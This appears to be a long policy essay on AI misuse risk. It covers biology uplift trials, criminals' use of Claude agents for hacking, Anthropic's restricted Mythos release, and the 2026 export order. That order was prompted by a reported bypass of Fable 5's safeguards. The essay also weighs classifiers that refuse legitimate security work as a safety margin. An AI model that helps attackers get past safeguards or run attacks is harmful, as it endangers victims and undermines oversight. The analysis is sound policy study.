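Even a clear statute would sort people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The encryption rules left all Americans, including criminals, free to use PGP. An export rule for AI would likewise leave American criminals free to use the models, and it would lock out foreign hospitals and software firms that want to find security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the two models from everyone.

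The digital rights group EFF, which supported Bernstein in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns about speech as restricting encryption did. It also cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the June order kept the best tools from defenders. The complaint is fair, but the comparison with encryption understates the risk from AI. Encryption protects data, and officials feared it would stop them from listening to communications. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so Metasploit is a closer precedent. Metasploit is easiest to defend where flaws are fixed quickly.

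The encryption dispute also bears on the records hosted services keep. Judge Fletcher wrote in 1999 that encryption might let people reclaim some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication. A developer that watches for misuse has to read requests, or have software read them, and many people tell a model things they would not put in an email. The stored conversations would be valuable to thieves and governments, much as the store of Clipper keys would have been. A developer can reduce the danger by deleting most records quickly and letting few employees see the rest, but this makes it harder to detect someone who spreads a plot over many harmless-looking questions.

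## Evidence on how much AI helps an unskilled person

Most people who download a hacking tool can't do much with it, and most readers of a virology paper couldn't repeat the experiment. Earlier controls relied on this shortage of skill, often implicitly. An AI model might remove it by explaining the paper, working out why an attempt failed, or doing the work itself. Researchers have run experiments to test for this effect in biology, with mixed results. For hacking, there is also a record of how criminals have used AI.

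### Ways of measuring uplift

The cheapest method is to give a model an exam of hundreds of questions and compare its score with those of human experts. A high score means that the model has useful knowledge, but an untrained person might not know what to ask or be able to act on the answer.

In a planning study, some participants get an AI model as well as the internet, others get only the internet, and experts grade both groups' plans. This measures how much the model helps people, but nobody carries out the plans, so the graders have to guess whether they would work.

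In a randomised laboratory trial, participants do the physical work, and researchers randomly choose which of them can use an AI model. If the participants with a model succeed more often, the model is probably the reason. Such trials take months to run and more months to analyse, so companies have usually replaced the models by the time the results are published.

The first large planning studies are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The same year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students'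 by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Newer models have helped more. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders thought even the best plans would not fully work. Trained people may well gain more than novices, because they can tell when the model is wrong.

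People can also take too much reassurance from small planning studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November test of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a virus better with the company's new model, Beam, than with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 things it would need to succeed in a laboratory. Reflection admits that the sample was small and contained a large outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A study that small can't rule out a real effect, and comparing two models doesn't show what either adds to an internet search.

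### Exams that models now pass

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced with the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems that virologists meet in the lab. The designers worked with 57 virologists and chose questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. A test-taker gets a question right only by selecting every correct answer from a list, so guessing seldom works.

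The designers also gave virologists questions from their own specialities, leaving out any that the virologists had helped to write or review. The virologists, who could use the internet, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the virologists, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Older models did less well, but even GPT-4o beat 53% of the virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

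Scores have risen modestly since. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026, and it scored 52%, higher than any of the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The research group Epoch AI has shown that on most other published exams of this kind, models score so close to full marks that the results no longer reveal which model is better.

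Novices can use some of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked through eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with models got just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as many. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them. The 28% is above the virologists' average, although the novices and virologists did not answer the same questions.

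Models can also do some laboratory work by instructing a robot instead of a person. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools and carry out many steps on their own, on tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading agents match or beat human experts. In one real experiment, a small OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. A novice doesn't need manual skill for the steps a robot can perform, though someone still has to own or hire the robot.

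### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied some branch of biology. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with every AI tool blocked. The companies' safety classifiers, which read requests and block forbidden ones, were off.

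Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

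The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four people in the group with models did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it, so the result is consistent with models seriously hindering people or helping them considerably.

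Other measures favoured the models slightly. In the cell task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the people with models reached 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

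So few participants finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an AI model that doubled the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

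Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. As the weeks passed, people with models found them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better in the cell task than light users. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach physical technique better than text does, and that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer.

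A smaller trial, with only ten participants, also found no clear effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the studies so far that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with bench work. That fairly describes the evidence on 2025 models and fits the argument of people who stress tacit knowledge.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, a step that needs no physical skill. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that most of them failed during the physical lab work.

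The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made both choices correctly in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore

$$\frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%, \quad \text{not} \quad \frac{12}{56} \approx 21\%.$$

The earlier models often gave bad advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

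This weakens the trial as evidence that physical skill is the main barrier, but it doesn't show that a new trial would find a large effect. The 29 people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% likely overstates how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice. More than half of the 29 still failed. Virus production, which few people completed, may depend more on technique.

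The trial mostly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for about the last two weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's tests of that model went beyond exams and included asking it to predict the results of unpublished experiments. An outside company also measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. There seems to be no comparable trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best evidence about physical skill concerns models more than a year old.

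### From a test result to a number of attacks

Even if a future trial found a clear gain, a company would still need to know how much more likely that gain made an attack. Luca Righetti's 2025 GovAI report, the source of the overall estimates of 0.15% and about 1% a year cited earlier, is the most detailed attempt to estimate this. Righetti multiplies the number of people of a given type by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. A sixth input is the number of deaths such an epidemic would cause.

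These are the central values for the 20 million or so people with a science or engineering degree but no doctorate in laboratory biology:

| Input | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Would not be caught or stopped | 67% | 67% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
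| Yearly chance of an epidemic from this group | 0.08% | 1.8% |

The last row comes from multiplying the others by 20 million. With AI help, for example,

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.11 \times 0.67 \times \frac{0.06}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.20 \approx 0.018.$$

The risk from this group alone is higher than the published total of about 1% for everyone, because Righetti gets that total from a simulation that draws each input from a wide range, and multiplying the middle values of those ranges doesn't generally give the same result. The comparison between the columns is more useful. The risk from this group rises 22-fold because the number of people with the skill rises elevenfold and the share of them who try doubles.

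In the simulation, AI help raises expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, with 2.5 million deaths as the central estimate for an epidemic. Righetti values the increase at roughly $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. These figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards. The outside reviewers' median estimate was lower, at 8,000 deaths with AI help.

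The result depends most on the assumption that future models will raise laboratory skill by 10 percentage points. The 2025 trial found no such gain, but it narrowly failed to rule one out. Its data allowed for a success rate up to 2.6 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, a gain of just over 10 points. Its participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, because they worked in a stocked laboratory on separate tasks.

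There is even less evidence for the yearly rate of attempts. Nobody can observe how many graduates in a hundred million would try to start an epidemic, or whether better tools would double that number. A tenfold error in this rate would change every result tenfold. The model is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Two people who accept the same laboratory result can still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger because they disagree about how many people would try.

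Forecasters in a separate survey expected a weaker link between skill and risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain in skill from AI.

### What the tests leave out

Sceptics think that studies of laboratory skill measure the wrong obstacle. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, and hardly any of the recipients have attacked anyone with a disease. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from. It is therefore hard to know whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.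 An attacker also has to obtain materials without arousing suspicion, work undetected for months and deliver the weapon, and hardly any tests cover those stages.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices. A resentful virologist, for example, already has the laboratory skills and may need help only with a particular problem. If the experts are right, exams and trials for beginners will miss the people who gain most from AI.

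SecureBio replies that some of the supposed obstacles are low. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills, which about 7,500 students use each year in a single international competition.

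The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI kept human cells alive, a task that the trial's designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But few people in either group completed the central tasks, even with all the equipment provided. The argument from numbers also gives some reason to worry less about AI. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills, then a low p, the chance that an able person tries, must explain much of the good record, and adding more able people raises the risk from a very low level.

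A better answer to the point about doctorates is that long training probably deters some violent people, and AI would give part of the skill to people who skip that training. No test of a model can determine whether these people would prefer a virus to a gun, because that depends on their motives.

Sceptics are also right that tests leave out practical obstacles, but AI may help with planning and logistics as well as with laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well. Leaving out an obstacle makes the test results too alarming only if AI gives little help in overcoming it.

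### Hackers who use AI

There is far more evidence on hacking, because attacks are common and some attackers use hosted models. AI can also do the whole job more easily in hacking than in laboratory work. A novice in a laboratory has to carry out a model's advice by hand and may wait days to learn that something went wrong. An AI agent can run a program, see within seconds whether it failed, read the error, fix the code and try again without its user's help.

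Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts had used Anthropic's Claude models to write malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used them for the harder and more dangerous task of moving from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered.

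Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers were using AI more for work inside their victims' networks and less for preparation such as fraudulent emails.

The least skilled users tried almost as many techniques as the most skilled, an average of about 16 compared with about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is plausible, but attempting a technique is easier than succeeding with it, and the study has no comparison group of hackers without AI.

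Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that individuals ran long campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a service that manages political campaigns.

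In another case, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In November 2025, Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored group that let an AI agent run most of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated use AI agents this way, and anyone could download free software to do the same.

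These cases are good evidence that one person can now do the work of a team, but weaker evidence about people with no skill, because several of the attackers seem to have known a fair amount already. For instance, two members of a Chinese group in the report were computing students, one of whom had worked at a security company. The claim about what the campaigns would once have required is also a judgement by the company's investigators, though a reasonable one given how much they saw.

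### What a company can see from its own accounts

The developer of a hosted model can see part of an attack unusually well. It can read a user's requests, the code the model writes and the commands an agent runs, often over several weeks. Police usually have to reconstruct this afterwards from what the attacker left behind. The developer can also connect accounts that share the same tools, close them and warn victims.

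But the developer learns about misuse only when its software or staff detect it, and nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. Anthropic had banned more accounts than these 832, but only these had enough detail to analyse. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The September cases are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and warns that they are not typical misuse. The company also cannot always tell whether an attack worked, or what the same person would have managed with a search engine.

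Identity checks are another weak point. Business customers reach a model through an API key, a long password that lets their software send requests billed to their account. The French-speaking activist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners, so checking who had opened an account would not have identified the attacker. Criminals now steal such keys to sell, and some pose as discount resellers of AI services to collect more.

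The company also can't see what its users do with other models. An attacker can ask Claude for one harmless-looking piece of a program and get the rest from a competitor's model, and neither developer would see the whole program. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer sees what the attacker does with it.

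## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the export order of June 2026

The developer of a hosted model can choose who uses it, as well as watch for misuse. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the US government decided who could use the next models in the series, and most of Anthropic's customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks.

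### Why Anthropic chose its users

Anthropic's main argument was that defenders needed to start early, because securing the world's software might take years and it expected the ability to find software flaws to spread before long, possibly to developers who cared less about safety. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

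The ability to write attacks worried people more than the ability to find flaws. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically used only 5 or 6% of discovered flaws. This is probably partly because turning a flaw into a working attack takes experts a lot of time. A model that does this in minutes or hours would let more people attack and make each attack more likely to succeed.

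The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 more organisations got access so they could check their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. The White House had reportedly resisted an earlier plan to add 70.

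These requirements mattered because, according to Just Security, at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos by May through one of Anthropic's vendors. A larger programme protects more software but is harder to secure, because every organisation that joins brings employees and suppliers who might misuse the model or lose a password.

### Repairs take longer than discoveries

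By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share holds for the rest, the projects contain about

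$$6{,}202 \times \frac{1{,}094}{1{,}752} \approx 3{,}870$$

serious flaws that the model has already found.

Far fewer of these flaws had reached anyone who could repair them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the code's maintainers, who had fixed 75. The count of fixes was early, since Anthropic's disclosure policy allows 90 days, and it missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with many worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses did better with their own code, and customers using a less capable public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

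Another model of similar ability would presumably find many of the same flaws, so a head start helps defenders only if they finish the repairs before attackers have such a model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months, which meant as early as the beginning of December.

### OpenAI takes applications

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, but let people apply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the programme was meant to address the difficulty of telling honest requests from criminal ones. A request to find the flaws in "my code" reads the same whether the code belongs to the user or to a victim, so a classifier based only on the request must either block many honest people or let some criminals through. Knowing who is asking gives the company more information for that decision.

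A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would expand its own trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and hoped to automate them. This reads like a criticism of Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the partners.

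Approved users mostly get permission to do more, rather than a more powerful model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that these users get fewer refusals when they study malicious software, look for flaws or test a fix. The safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords or attacking someone else's system. OpenAI trained the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test.

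The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak. In late November 2026, OpenAI offered these levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised security models |

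An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan and has to prove their identity. OpenAI also requires a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. Existing users had until 1 October to get one. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the model for. Paying more does not guarantee approval, and approved users may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

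The hardware key makes it much harder to take over an approved account. Requests sent directly from a customer's software to GPT-6 Cyber, the most permissive model, must also come from pre-approved internet addresses. This requirement would hinder someone like the French-speaking activist who used other customers' stolen API keys to attack political parties.

Identity checks are less effective against a real security professional with bad intentions. They link an account to a name, which should deter some people and help the police afterwards, but they don't reveal what the account holder plans to do. Checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners had to apply again.

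OpenAI's programme has also moved closer to Anthropic's. Individuals can still apply, but Blue does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI reserves the specialised models almost entirely for organisations. As models become more dangerous, a developer presumably wants more assurance than an identity document can give, and an organisation can offer it through its security department, a contract and its reputation.

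### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release at this level, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

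Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards on security work. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company risked criminal charges if it disobeyed, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

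Anthropic could not tell quickly and reliably which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Asking users for a passport would have solved only part of the problem, because many companies build Claude into their own sales tools and programming software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. To obey the order, such a company might have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose request could reach the model indirectly.

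### An "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department normally controls an export by publishing a rule that covers a type of product. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter to notify it that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

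Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the order applied to every foreigner, so even a Canadian hospital needed a licence. The firm knows of no precedent for applying the regulation so broadly.

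The second ground was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned whether the department had used it properly. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether it had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law requires before the government identifies a technology for control. They also asked who had tested the model, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

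Both grounds also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Export lawyers focused on this claim, which is doubtful. Mayer Brown adds that the department's website still carries three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

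The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

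Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the bypass exposed a few simple, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones and a Chinese model, and all eight could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

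If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no help they couldn't already get elsewhere. But officials could worry about Fable 5's safeguards without thinking that this bypass was dangerous. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious bypasses were about to appear. Fable 5 used the same model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use without safeguards, and Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually.

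Anthropic had some evidence against this worry too. Testers from the company, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a broad bypass. Anthropic also argued that a government that withdrew models over narrow bypasses would have to stop nearly every new release, since every developer's safeguards have some. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that nobody can build a useful model that is impossible to misuse, and thinks the aim should be to make misuse difficult.

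On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify withdrawing the model. The case for testing the safeguards further was stronger, but it also applied to other companies' models, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict. This led some observers to suspect a different motive. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

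Anthropic was in an awkward position because it agreed that the government should have this kind of power. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted officials to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He wanted this done under a law with testing, published standards and protection against political favouritism, none of which were in the letter to Anthropic.

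### How access came back

The government first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and that Fable 5 stayed under the order.

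This was sensible if the aim was to protect software, since the approved organisations were the ones best placed to use the model for defence. It also meant that a cabinet secretary now decided, organisation by organisation, who could use a commercial product. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had given to the government, at the government's request.

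The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised to:

- give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
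- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic has its classifiers refuse some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it had already made Fable 5's margin larger than any before. A hypothetical example shows why security professionals objected. Suppose users send a million requests about security each week, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the others blocks 90 requests from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 10%, the classifier blocks nine more requests from attackers and about 80,000 more from honest users.

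Whether that is worth it depends on what the nine requests could have done. Most people would accept the inconvenience if each request might have led to an attack on a power grid. But if the requests would only have exposed flaws that a weaker model could find, the margin mostly keeps honest users from fixing those flaws. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are therefore drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale would measure how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. Amazon's finding would apparently score low on at least the first measure, the ability gained beyond existing tools.

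Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the order but offered little reassurance about future ones. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, he complained of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and pointed out that the same department allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

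### Who waits longest for defensive tools

Long before the order, people had objected that selective access is unfair. The first organisations Anthropic admitted were among the richest in the world and already had excellent security teams. Just Security notes that schools, hospitals and utilities often cannot afford good defences, and that some depend on old systems that no longer receive fixes. European governments complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Poorer countries have even less influence over it. OpenAI's programme is open to more people, but it requires a paid plan and is unavailable in some regions.

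Anthropic replies that most organisations do not write the software they depend on, so when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used product, all its users can benefit. This is a good argument for products like Firefox, because a clinic in Malawi gets Mozilla's 271 repairs free, just as a bank in New York does. The argument also supports choosing partners by how many people depend on their code, which is how Anthropic says it chooses them.

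The argument is weaker where repairs don't reach the user, as with the Microsoft patch that WannaCry's victims had not installed. Local software is another gap, since no Glasswing partner will check a program that a contractor wrote for one town's waterworks. The town would need its own access to a good model, or a security firm with that access. Just Security expects many such organisations to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access. The move would probably make them safer but even more dependent on those companies.

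A general release on the first day would not have solved this, because a small hospital has few people who could use Mythos to repair its systems, while criminals could start using it to attack them immediately. A short head start for the makers of common software probably protects such a hospital better than equal access would. The case for a head start weakens as the wait grows longer, particularly if the partners have finished their most urgent repairs and the hospital still has no usable tool. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners even after the expansion.

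Anthropic serves some of those outside Glasswing in two other ways. Through its Cyber Verification Program, it removes certain safeguards for security professionals whose work it has checked, and it sells a tool that uses its public models to scan a customer's own code. Overly cautious classifiers add to the unfairness for everyone else, because a small firm's only security engineer gets refusals that a Glasswing partner does not.

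### From June to December

The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary review of frontier models, gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing the models' hacking abilities. It also created a clearinghouse through which agencies handle newly discovered software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The order gave officials no new power to block a release, which may be why the Commerce Department turned to export law. Rozenshtein argued that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the procedure. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of the House introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch" in July.

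California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither law licenses users. A company that checks its customers' identities or restricts a model to a few chosen customers is therefore mostly following its own rules. Reddie warns that governments are coming to rely on companies to control access, although the companies' commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

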